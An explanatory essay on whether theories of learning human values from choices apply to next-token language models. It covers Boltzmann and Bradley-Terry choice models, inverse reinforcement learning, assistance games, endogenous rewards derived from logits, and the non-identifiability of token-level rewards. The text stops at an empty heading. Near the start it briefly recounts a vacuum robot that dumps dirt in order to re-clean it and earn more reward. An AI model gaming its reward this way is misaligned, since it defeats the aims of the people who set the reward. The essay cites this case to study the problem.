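# Can theories of learning human values from choices be extended to next-token language models?

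## What do theories of value learning assume, and what does a language model do?

Value learning is the project of inferring what people want, usually from their behaviour, so that a machine can act on it. The project exists because what people want is hard to write down. Engineers who train a machine by reinforcement learning give it a reward function, which assigns a numerical score to actions or outcomes, and adjust the machine until its behaviour scores well. A slightly wrong reward function can produce badly wrong behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Value learning replaces the engineer's guess at the right reward function with an estimate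 based on human behaviour.

Researchers developed most of this theory for robots and other machines that act on a goal. But language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, first learn only to predict the next piece of a text. That text comes from a vast number of people, most of whom were not telling a machine what they wanted. Whether the theory extends to language models depends on what it needs to work, which a very small example can show.

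### One cup of tea

A woman in a kitchen with both tea and coffee makes tea. A household robot has to work out from this choice what to make her tomorrow.

For that, the robot needs four things. The first is a chooser, the person whose wants the choice reflects. If her husband picked the drink for her, the robot has mostly learned about him. The second is an option set, meaning the alternatives she had in view. If there was no coffee in the house, the robot learns nothing about coffee from her choosing tea. The third is the observed choice, a record of what she took. From here on, "choice data" means this record together with the option set. The fourth is a model of how reward produces choice. People who like tea better still drink coffee on some mornings, so the robot needs a rule for how much to infer from a single cup.

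The usual rule is the Boltzmann choice model. It makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by a temperature:

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp(r(c)/T)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(r(c')/T)}$$

Here $C$ is the option set, $r(c)$ is the reward of option $c$, and $T$ is the temperature. At a low temperature the chooser nearly always takes the best option, and at a high temperature she picks almost at random. Many papers write $\beta$ for $1/T$ and call it the rationality parameter.

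With only two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{tea over coffee}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(r_{\text{tea}} - r_{\text{coffee}})/T\right)}$$

If tea gives her a reward of 2, coffee gives her 1, and the temperature is 1, she makes tea with probability 0.73. That probability is 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.55 at a temperature of 5. Value learning reverses the calculation, inferring rewards from choices. If the robot sees her make tea on 73 mornings out of 100 and assumes a temperature of 1, it estimates that tea's reward is higher than coffee's by log(73/27), or about 1.

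Rewards of 102 and 101 would have produced the same choices as 2 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap between rewards enters the formula. Choices don't determine the size of that gap either, because they fix only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards (Pitis, 2026, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*). A woman who slightly prefers tea and chooses carefully leaves the same record as one who adores tea and chooses carelessly. So even in the easiest case, with a known chooser and menu, the robot learns only the order of her preferences and the relative sizes of some gaps between them. To learn more, it has to assume something about how careful she is.

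The exponential has a justification beyond convenience. Adding water to the menu with a reward of 0 changes the probabilities, at a temperature of 1, to 0.67 for tea, 0.24 for coffee and 0.09 for water, but tea is still 2.7 times as likely as coffee. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding an option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the others. Pitis uses a slightly stronger version, in which that ratio depends only on the difference between the two options' values. The ratio of tea to coffee times the ratio of coffee to water must equal the ratio of tea to water, so the function that converts value differences into probability ratios must turn sums into products. The only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. The argument needs at least three options. With only two, any increasing function of the difference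 would satisfy the condition, so the precise Bradley-Terry curve is a further assumption.

Independence also fails, which matters a good deal for text. Pitis imagines a language model picking among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann model treats each paraphrase as a separate alternative and puts about 91% of the probability on what is really one answer. An observer who uses this model to infer values from choices will misjudge what somebody values, because an idea that people can phrase in ten ways looks more popular, or each phrasing looks less popular, depending on how the observer counts. One known repair groups near-duplicates into nests before applying the formula, but somebody has to decide what counts as a duplicate.

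Real people also violate the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two of these assumptions, that only reward differences matter and that preferences are transitive (if someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, they should prefer tea to water), and states that both are violated in practice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the model as the standard account of human decisions in this kind of training, usually with a single fixed $\beta$ to represent every kind of human error.

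### Behaviour that unfolds over time

Most behaviour is a sequence of decisions in which an early step matters because of where it leads, as when someone fills a kettle to make tea. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) recovers a reward function from such behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed this as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and showed that many reward functions fit the same observations. A reward of zero for everything fits any observation, because it makes every course of action optimal, and many less trivial functions fit as well. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. They use a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but nothing in the behaviour confirms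 that it is the right one. Later versions of IRL replace the assumption of optimal behaviour with the Boltzmann model, which treats the person as a "noisy" expert who usually does the better thing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in running IRL on a person and giving the resulting reward function to a robot. The first is that a robot that learns its reward function from watching people in the morning will try to get coffee for itself, when it was meant to fetch coffee for them. The second, which is harder to fix, is that IRL models the person as acting alone and as efficiently as she can, whereas a person who knows the robot is learning from her slows down, explains things and shows it where the spare coffee filters are.

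Their alternative is the assistance game, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ represents what the human wants. The human observes $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it and has to learn more from the human's actions.

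A toy example from the same paper shows how much this changes. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$, so she very slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out treating every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that $\theta$ is above one half, 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each to signal that $\theta$ is close to one half, she gives up 0.04 on her own turn, but a robot that interprets the signal correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

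In an assistance game, an observer who reads the human's best action as a plain choice can misjudge what she wants. The observer has to know whether she was acting for her own benefit or teaching. The game also requires someone who knows $\theta$. That has not changed in a decade, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still starts with a human who knows the objective and a robot that does not. This assumes a lot about people, even if someone could build such a game at the scale of a language model.

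### Any behaviour as a choice

By 2020 researchers had collected many other sources of evidence about reward, such as corrections, shut-downs and spoken orders, each with its own method. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put them under one roof. Their proposal is that nearly any human behaviour can count as a choice, often an unspoken one, from a set of options. To use it, the robot needs that option set and a grounding function, which maps every option to something the robot could do. The grounding is necessary because the reward function scores only courses of action (in their terms, trajectories). The sentence "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own. With $\psi(c)$ for the course of action that option $c$ maps to, the choice model becomes

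$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(r(\psi(c))/T)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(r(\psi(c'))/T)}$$

and the robot updates its beliefs about the reward function $r$ by Bayes' rule, multiplying this probability by how plausible it found $r$ beforehand. Where an option maps to several possible courses of action, their average reward takes the place of $r(\psi(c))$.

| What the person does | Option set | What each option maps to |
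|---|---|---|
| Compares two robot motions | The two motions | Itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every motion she could have shown | Itself |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or leaving it alone | Standing still from then on, or finishing the motion under way |
| Gives an instruction | All the instructions that suit the task | The motions that comply with it, all equally likely |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The human actions that could have led there |

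Pressing a robot's off switch stops it. Under this scheme, the robot also interprets the press as a choice, which reveals that the person preferred the robot being motionless to whatever it was about to do. The robot can then use that information in other situations.

The list already includes language, which is encouraging for extending the theory to text. Jeon and colleagues consider the order "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves would obey this order, but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. The robot can infer that the person did not want this if its option set includes the instructions the person could have given but didn't. Their treatment of instructions matches the rational speech acts model, a standard account in linguistics and psychology of how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says.

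The encouragement has limits. Someone instructing a robot has only a narrow set of other things they might have said, and the instruction has a fairly clear link to what the robot should do. A murder scene in a novel has no such link, and it is far from obvious which sentences the writer was choosing among, except that the set was not narrow.

Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit option set is risky, because the observer never sees it and may get it wrong. In the kitchen example, suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely, that tea is worth one unit more to her than coffee or one unit less. If she has tea three times in a row and the robot assumes coffee was available, it correctly calculates a 95% probability for the first hypothesis. But if the coffee ran out last week, those three cups are no evidence of her preference, and the probability should still be 50%. More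 cups would make the robot more confident without giving it any more evidence.

### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

$$P(v \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u)}$$

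where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the opening "The color of the sky is" as an example. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "blue" with a logit of 5, "grey" with 3 and "falling" with 1, softmax would give them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

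Training compares such predictions with real text. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that product, averaged over the training data:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

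If the next word in the text is "blue", the loss at that step is 0.14. If it is "grey", the loss is 2.14, and training adjusts the network so that "grey" becomes slightly more likely after similar openings. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows in the data. The formula doesn't measure whether a continuation is good, true or wanted. If 73% of writers who wrote "this morning I made myself a cup of" continued with "tea", the ideal predicted probability of "tea" is 0.73, whether each writer wavers between tea and coffee or most have never drunk coffee.

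Softmax is the Boltzmann formula from the kitchen example, with logits in place of rewards and a temperature of 1. The similarity holds up to a point, and Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a series of decisions in which each token is an action and only the reward is missing. But people use the same formula to turn scores into probabilities in many other settings. A weather model can use it to give rain a 73% probability, and this doesn't imply that the model prefers rain.

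Training that stops here produces a base model, and base models behave oddly in conversation. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that base model, answered in two sentences. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) describes a small base model, Ministral-3-8B-Base, that was asked to list three causes of World War I. It continued as though the request were on a homework-help website, adding the names of the user who had asked and the user who had answered, and the times of both posts.

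Post-training separates the two kinds of model. Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to carefully chosen examples of questions with good answers. Preference fine-tuning collects human comparisons between responses, commonly fits a Bradley-Terry model to them, and trains the language model to score well under the fitted model, so it already involves value learning in the sense of the kitchen example. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding, and reinforces whatever succeeded. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) distinguishes prediction, which fits a fixed body of outside text, from reinforcement learning, which trains on what the model itself produces.

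The systems that people use in 2026 have all been through post-training after learning to predict text, and many of them run as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. By Lambert's figures, pre-training once took nearly all the processor time. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model of early 2025, used 147,000 hours for its reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pre-train its base model. Reinforcement learning's share has grown since. Developers also now change their pre-training recipes to prepare for the reinforcement learning that follows, as Singh (2026) told an engineering conference in *The Base Model is Dead*, so even the base model is no longer quite a plain predictor of web text. A theory that covered only next-token prediction would therefore describe only part of current systems, but it would still be worth having because post-training starts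 from what the predictor has learned.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Set the four ingredients beside next-token prediction and the option set looks, for once, like the easy part. The vocabulary is a finite list that anyone can print out. The trouble is with the chooser, because there are two candidates. A writer produced the next token in the training text, and the model produces the next token when it generates. The subject accordingly splits into two questions:

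- Is human text choice data about the people who wrote it?
- Are a model's outputs choices of its own, and do they express values?

The homework page shows how different these are. If Ministral-3-8B-Base copied it almost word for word from the training text, then one person once typed that question and another answered it, and we could ask what their words reveal about what they wanted. The answer would be about those two people, and the model would only supply an imperfect copy of what they wrote. No fact about them would settle whether the model preferred anything when it generated the page.

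The two questions can have different answers. Text might be excellent evidence of what people want even if the model that predicts it has no preference about whether they get it. Text might instead be hopeless as choice data, because the writers' options are unknown and some writers were joking or inventing. A post-trained agent could still choose among real options so consistently that a reward function describes it well, but the people whose text trained the agent might want something other than what that function rewards.

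## Can next-token prediction be written as a decision problem?

Next-token prediction can be written as a decision problem. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that a network trained only to predict the next token has already solved a standard problem in inverse reinforcement learning. A few lines of arithmetic on its logits then produce a reward function, with no human comparisons or further training. The derivation also shows why this result doesn't establish that the reward function reflects what the writers wanted, or that the network was pursuing a reward.

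### Writing as a series of moves

A token-level decision process treats writing as a series of choices. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the choice of the next token from the vocabulary. The new state is the old text with that token added. For example, if the state is "This morning I made myself a cup of", the action "tea" always leads to "This morning I made myself a cup of tea". The process ends at an end-of-text marker or at a maximum length. Li and colleagues pad every response to the same length of $H$ tokens to keep the algebra simple.

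The game is unusual in two ways. The current state and the player's chosen token fully determine the next state, and no state repeats, because each one contains all the text before it.

The missing piece is the reward $r(s,a)$ for adding token $a$ to text $s$. A token matters partly for what it makes possible later. People also continue the same opening in different ways, so an agent that always took the single best action would be a poor model of them. The usual remedy is to imagine an agent that maximises its total reward plus an entropy bonus, which rewards it for varying its behaviour. For each token, the bonus is minus the logarithm of the probability with which the agent picks it. At a temperature of 1, the best such agent satisfies three equations:

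$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s \oplus a)$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

Here $s \oplus a$ is the text $s$ with the token $a$ appended. The action value $Q$ is a token's own reward plus the value of the text it leads to. The soft value $V$ summarizes everything that can still follow from a state, and is zero once the text is finished. The last line is the Boltzmann choice model again, with action values in place of rewards. If "blue", "grey" and "falling" had action values of 5, 3 and 1, the soft value of "The color of the sky is" would be 5.14, slightly more than the highest action value, because the agent also earns a bonus for giving the other options some probability.

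### From likelihood to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning runs these equations backwards, from observed texts to a reward. In the maximum-entropy version, which Li and colleagues start from, the task is to find a reward function under which the observed texts do well compared with the best that any agent could do. For a single text, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - V(s_1)$$

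The sum is the total reward for the text. $V(s_1)$ is the highest total, including the bonus, that an agent could expect from the same prompt. Without the $V(s_1)$ term, the method could improve its score indefinitely by raising every reward.

Now replace the reward with action values. The first of the three equations gives $r(s_h,a_h) = Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1})$. After this substitution the expression contains one soft value for every state from $s_1$ onwards, and the last of them is zero, so pairing each soft value with the action value from the same state gives

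$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left[ Q(s_h, a_h) - V(s_h) \right] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left[ Q(s_h, a_h) - \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s_h, a') \right]$$

This is the "offline" form of the objective, so called because it needs only a fixed collection of texts and never requires an agent to write anything. One step remains. Since $Q$ is the logarithm of $\exp Q$, each bracket is the logarithm of a fraction:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\exp Q(s_h, a_h)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s_h, a')}$$

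The fraction is a softmax. If we replace $Q$ with logits, the whole expression becomes the log-probability that a language model gives to the text, which is the negative of the next-token loss. The logits that minimise the loss therefore also maximise the IRL objective. A real network gets close to that minimum but doesn't reach it, so its logits are an approximate solution to the IRL problem.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had earlier recast inverse soft-Q-learning, the method behind this objective, as likelihood training with one extra term. Li and colleagues observed that the plain likelihood is enough without that term.

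To extract the reward, they apply what they call the inverse soft Bellman operator, which is the first equation solved for $r$. With $z$ for the logits:

$$\hat r(s_h, a_h) = z(s_h, a_h) - \log \sum_{a'} \exp z(s_{h+1}, a')$$

In words, take the logit of the token and subtract the soft value of the text it leads to. This is the endogenous reward. (At a temperature other than 1, every reward is multiplied by that temperature, so the absolute size of the rewards is arbitrary here too.) A token's logit equals its log-probability plus the soft value of the state it came from, so the same reward can also be written as

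$$\hat r(s_h, a_h) = \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})$$

Adding this up over a response, each soft value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the first survives:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat r(s_h, a_h) = \log \pi(\text{response} \mid s_1) + V(s_1)$$

The term $V(s_1)$ depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when comparing two responses to the same prompt, and the comparison depends only on which response the model assigns a higher probability. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion, noting that a response that is frequent in the training data will tend to have a high reward. They also used the endogenous reward to judge chatbot answers, with some success, but the derivation does not show that probable text is good.

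The result is also somewhat circular. An agent that maximizes the endogenous reward with the entropy bonus, at the same temperature, will reproduce the language model that the reward was derived from. Without the bonus, the agent will always give the most probable response, which is not how the people who wrote the training data behaved.

### The same equations without an agent

The same equations can be derived without the agent, bonus and best policy used so far. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives them from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

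Energy-based and autoregressive models assign probabilities to texts differently. An energy-based model gives each complete response $y$ one score $R(y)$ and makes its probability proportional to $\exp R(y)$. This is the Boltzmann choice model with whole responses as the options. Energy-based models are hard to use because normalizing the probabilities requires summing over every possible response. An autoregressive model, the ordinary kind of language model, scores one token at a time.

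Suppose the score of a response is the sum of a reward for each token. To find the probability of the last token given the rest, add up over all possible last tokens. That sum is $\exp V(s_H)$, so the last token's probability is $\exp(r(s_H,a_H) - V(s_H))$. Now ask about the token before it. All the possible endings have been added together into the factor $\exp V(s_H)$, and that factor depends on which token came second to last. The effective score of the second-to-last token is therefore its own reward plus $V(s_H)$. Repeating this back to the start of the response gives, at every step,

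$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s \oplus a)$$

where $q$ is the next-token score. This is the first equation of the entropy-loving agent, and it came from adding and dividing probabilities.

Blondel and colleagues prove that the correspondence between token rewards and next-token scores is exact and one-to-one. The computation needed to get rewards from scores grows only in proportion to the length of the response. Getting scores from rewards takes exponentially more computation as the response gets longer, because it means considering every possible continuation. Ordinary training avoids this computation by fitting the next-token scores directly to text.

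If a reward applies only to a complete response, as a mark does to an essay, we can still assign all of it to the final token and zero to every earlier token.

### What this implies about looking ahead

The ideal score for a token includes the soft value of the text it leads to, which is a sum over all possible continuations. A perfect next-token predictor therefore takes account of the entire future of the text. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, says in its plain-language summary that such a predictor acts "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The correspondence weakens the common complaint that a system that predicts one token at a time cannot plan.

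A network can predict text as if it were planning ahead without actually doing so. The probability that a text begins in a certain way is always the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin that way, whatever produced them. Consider limericks that open "There once was a man from". Poets prefer place names that have rhymes, so those names follow the opening more often, and an ideal predictor gives them a higher probability. The poets did the planning that explains this pattern. A network could match the frequencies by working out rhymes in advance or by learning which place names are common in limericks, and we can't tell which from the equation.

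The result also assumes an ideal that real networks may not reach. Blondel and colleagues prove it for functions that can take any value for each text and token, and they acknowledge that it ignores training and approximation errors. An actual network has to compute both the immediate reward and a summary of all possible futures from the preceding text alone. Blondel and colleagues show that the divergence between the energy-based model's distribution and the predictor's is at most twice the maximum length times the largest error in any next-token score, but this bound allows small errors to add up over a long response. Earlier critics had argued that next-token training is inherently short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues reply that the minimum of the loss does account for future tokens, and that the problem is the difficulty of reaching it.

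### A language with four texts

A tiny language makes it possible to check all this by hand. It has two letters, and every text is exactly two letters long. The probabilities are

$$p(aa)=0.40, \quad p(ab)=0.10, \quad p(ba)=0.25, \quad p(bb)=0.25$$

A next-token model of this language gives each letter a probability of 0.5 at the start and after a $b$. After an $a$, it gives $a$ a probability of 0.8 and $b$ a probability of 0.2.

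The first example is a writer who cares only about the finished text. The first letter earns no reward, and the second earns the log-probability of the complete string, which is −0.92 for $aa$, −2.30 for $ab$ and −1.39 for each of the other two. The soft value after an $a$ is log(0.40 + 0.10), or −0.69. After a $b$ it is log(0.25 + 0.25), which is the same, so the writer starts with each letter half the time. After an $a$, the rewards of −0.92 and −2.30 produce probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The writer's choices therefore match the model's probabilities. The soft value differs from a search for the best outcome because it counts every continuation. Although $aa$ has the highest reward, the writer is no more likely to start with $a$ than with $b$, because the probabilities of the two possible strings add up to 0.50 in both cases.

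Now suppose the writer considers only the current letter. Each letter earns a reward equal to its log-probability, so either opening earns −0.69, and after an $a$ the next letter earns −0.22 for $a$ and −1.61 for $b$. The soft value is now zero in every state, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The rewards alone therefore reproduce the same model.

These two writers produce identical text, although only one of them looks ahead. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that many IRL methods treat the value of every state as the same constant, which amounts to assuming a writer who doesn't look ahead. The assumption is convenient, but the writer's behaviour can neither support nor refute it.

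### The predictions do not fix the rewards of single tokens

Adding a constant to all the logits in a state doesn't change the softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits, just as the choice between tea and coffee depends only on the difference between their rewards. But it does change the endogenous reward, which is calculated by subtracting the soft value of the next state, and that value rises with the logits there.

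Suppose a network for the two-letter language has logits of 0 and 0 at the start, 1.39 and 0 after an $a$, and 0 and 0 after a $b$. A second network is identical except that both logits after an $a$ are 2 lower. The two networks make the same predictions. The last two columns below show their endogenous rewards, beside the rewards of the two imaginary writers.

| | All reward on the last letter | Each letter's log-probability | First network | Second network |
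|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with $a$ | 0 | −0.69 | −1.61 | 0.39 |
| Opening with $b$ | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| $a$ after $a$ | −0.92 | −0.22 | 1.39 | −0.61 |
| $b$ after $a$ | −2.30 | −1.61 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Either letter after $b$ | −1.39 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for $aa$ | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total for $ab$ | −2.30 | −2.30 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Total for $ba$ or $bb$ | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

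Opening with $a$ is worse than opening with $b$ under the first network's rewards and better under the second's, while the two imaginary writers are indifferent. Anyone who used these rewards to decide whether the language's writers like to begin with $a$ would get three different answers from four equally good fits. The totals are the same in every column except for a constant of 0.69, which is the networks' soft value at the start.

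Moving reward between steps in this way is called reward shaping. It assigns each state an arbitrary number, called its potential, then adds the current state's potential to the reward and subtracts the next state's. When the rewards are summed over a whole text, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. The endogenous reward is log-probability shaped in this way, with the network's soft values as the potentials.

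Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any choice of a value for each state, exactly one reward function produces that policy with those values. So the policy contains no information about the values. This matches the count in the two-letter language, where six rewards have to reproduce three independent probabilities, leaving three free numbers, one for each unfinished text. A real language model also has one free number for every unfinished text. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to finite sequences with very general states and actions. In that setting, the only change to the rewards that leaves behaviour unchanged is shaping with a potential that is zero at the end.

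Li and colleagues accept the ambiguity. They write that even perfect knowledge of the writers' policy would not be enough to approximate the writers' true reward, and they guarantee the reward's accuracy only for comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt, where the ambiguity cancels. But these methods are appealing partly because they offer a score for each token. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), which separately proves that fine-tuning on demonstrations is a form of inverse Q-learning, recommends its version because it assigns credit token by token. Such a score can be useful in training, but it should not be taken as a measure of how much anybody valued the token.

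### Does a smallest reward solve the problem?

*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models on their own reasoning, claims that the ambiguity disappears for language models. It accepts that two rewards that produce the same behaviour can differ by a potential. But a language model has to normalise its scores over a finite vocabulary at every step, and the paper argues that this fixes the potential. The endogenous reward would then be the unique "minimal-norm" reward that fits the data, meaning the one whose values are smallest overall.

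The argument fails because normalising the scores removes the constant. A given set of logits has a definite soft value, but the data don't determine the logits, and both networks in the table normalise their scores perfectly. Other features of training, such as penalties on large weights, may push a real network towards particular logits. Its token-level rewards would then partly reflect the engineers' settings.

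Asking for the smallest reward is more sensible, and Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) do this properly in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Among all the rewards that fit, they select the one with the smallest average square and prove that it is unique. They note that this only selects a representative, and that the reward remains ambiguous without such a criterion. Their setting also differs from text because it discounts future rewards and assumes that behaviour settles into a steady pattern of revisiting states, whereas a text never returns to an earlier state.

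The same method works in the two-letter language. If each squared reward is weighted by how often its letter occurs, as in Belomestny and colleagues' version, the smallest reward function gives 0.05 for opening with $a$ and −0.05 for opening with $b$. If all six squared rewards are weighted equally, it gives −0.07 for $a$ and 0.07 for $b$. Each answer is unique, but they rank the two openings in opposite orders, and neither matches the endogenous reward of either network. A minimal-norm condition restores uniqueness only by adding the analyst's preference for small numbers, under a measure of size that the analyst also chose.

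Cao and colleagues offer a better remedy, which is to gather more evidence. If two agents have the same reward but discount the future differently, or if their actions have sufficiently different consequences, comparing their behaviour can determine the reward up to a constant. This is hard to arrange for text, because it would require the same writers, with the same wants, in a world where typing a word did something other than add that word to the text.

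Another of their remedies is to assume that rewards don't change over time. In many decision problems, this assumption rules out some behaviour. In a token-level process it rules out nothing, because the state already determines the length of the text, so any reward that changes with time can be rewritten as one that depends on the state. Their proof also requires that the agent can return to its starting state, which is impossible if it only adds tokens.

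### Rewards for text that nobody chose

A reward always exists, which is a more basic problem than the freedom to choose one. Cao and colleagues' theorem covers every policy that gives each action a positive probability, and softmax gives every token a positive probability. So any language model has a reward function, no matter where its probabilities came from.

Let $a$ stand for a dry day and $b$ for a wet one. The four probabilities could then describe the weather over a weekend, with both days dry 40% of the time. All the columns of the table still apply, including a reward for a dry Saturday and a soft value for Sunday's possible weather. The probabilities are exactly those of an agent that maximises these with an entropy bonus, even though nobody is choosing the weather.

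Blondel and colleagues' experiments also show, though they weren't designed to, that the mathematics works for texts nobody chose. The researchers trained very small networks on languages with few enough texts to compute sums over all of them exactly, such as one with 8 tokens and texts of length 4, which has 4,096 texts. They set the texts' probabilities using either a formula that makes a few texts common and most rare, or random numbers. An energy-based model and a next-token model reached the same minimum loss. With data from the formula, the next-token logits also approached those calculated from the energy-based model's scores, once the researchers had subtracted the average logit in each state to remove the arbitrary constant. With the random data, which were heavily concentrated on one text, the distributions came to agree, but the logits could still differ.

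*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, lists two assumptions behind the endogenous reward: that generating text is a deterministic token-level process, and that the training data are near-optimal demonstrations by experts. The algebra uses only the first, since the likelihood equals the IRL objective for any collection of texts, including random ones. Li and colleagues need the second assumption, which brings in the writers' values, only for their two guarantees about how useful the endogenous reward is. Both guarantees suppose that the writers are acting optimally, apart from the entropy bonus, for some true reward. The first says that if the model's log-probabilities are also close to the writers', the endogenous reward will predict preferences between responses close to those that the true reward implies. The second limits how far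 a model trained further, by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward, can fall short of the writers, as measured by the true reward. This limit grows in proportion to the length of the response, while the corresponding limit for the original predictor grows with the square of the length. These are reasonable theorems, but they assume that the text is choice data, so they can't be evidence that it is.

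Evidence of choice would have to come from a test that a process that makes no choices, such as the weather, could fail. Cao and colleagues explain that economists wanted to recover people's rewards to predict what they would do after their circumstances changed. Someone who knows that a woman prefers tea to coffee can predict her order in a café she has never visited. A reward inferred from the probabilities of a fixed body of text can't support such a prediction without a further claim about who was choosing and what they were choosing between.

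## What does a reward recovered from text alone measure?

The endogenous reward ranks complete responses to a prompt by their probability, so it measures how typical a response is, down to the exact wording. Whether it also measures quality depends on whether the people who wrote the training text usually wrote good responses.

### When is a likely answer a good one?

Probability measures quality perfectly if everyone who answers a prompt follows the Boltzmann choice model, with whole responses as the options and a response's quality as its reward. At a temperature of 1, the log-probability of a response is then its quality plus a constant, so a response that is one unit better is 2.7 times as common. The error bounds of Li and colleagues depend on a similar assumption, that a single optimal expert wrote the training text.

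Most web text has no such author. The student who typed the World War I question on a homework site wanted help, and whoever answered may have wanted to be useful, to show off or to finish quickly. Many people with different aims continue the same opening, and a predictor has to fit all their continuations. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* favours applying IRL to carefully chosen text, but says that pre-training data are in a sense less optimal and less representative of the behaviour people want from a model.

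Even when most writers are right, the exact wording can distort the ranking. Suppose 80% of writers give the right answer to a question, in twenty equally common phrasings, and 10% repeat a wrong slogan word for word. Each correct phrasing has a probability of 0.04 and the slogan has 0.10, so the slogan gets the higher reward. Length also distorts the ranking, because each extra token multiplies the probability of the response by a number below one. A ten-token dismissive reply with a probability of 0.5 per token has a log-probability of −6.9, while a 200-token explanation has −44.6 even with a probability of 0.8 per token.

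If we assume the expert is optimal, neither of these would be a mistake. The slogan's popularity would show that it was the best thing to write.

The guarantee about preferences is also weak for long responses. At a temperature of 1, it is

$$|P_{\text{true}} - P_{\text{endogenous}}| \le \frac{H\varepsilon}{2}$$

where the left side is the gap between the two rewards' probabilities of preferring one response to another, $H$ is the length in tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the model's log-probability and the expert's for any token in any context. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the guarantee therefore rules nothing out unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.002, and a real network is unlikely to be that accurate about every rare word. Whether the endogenous reward is any good is mostly a question for experiments.

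### Ranking other models' answers

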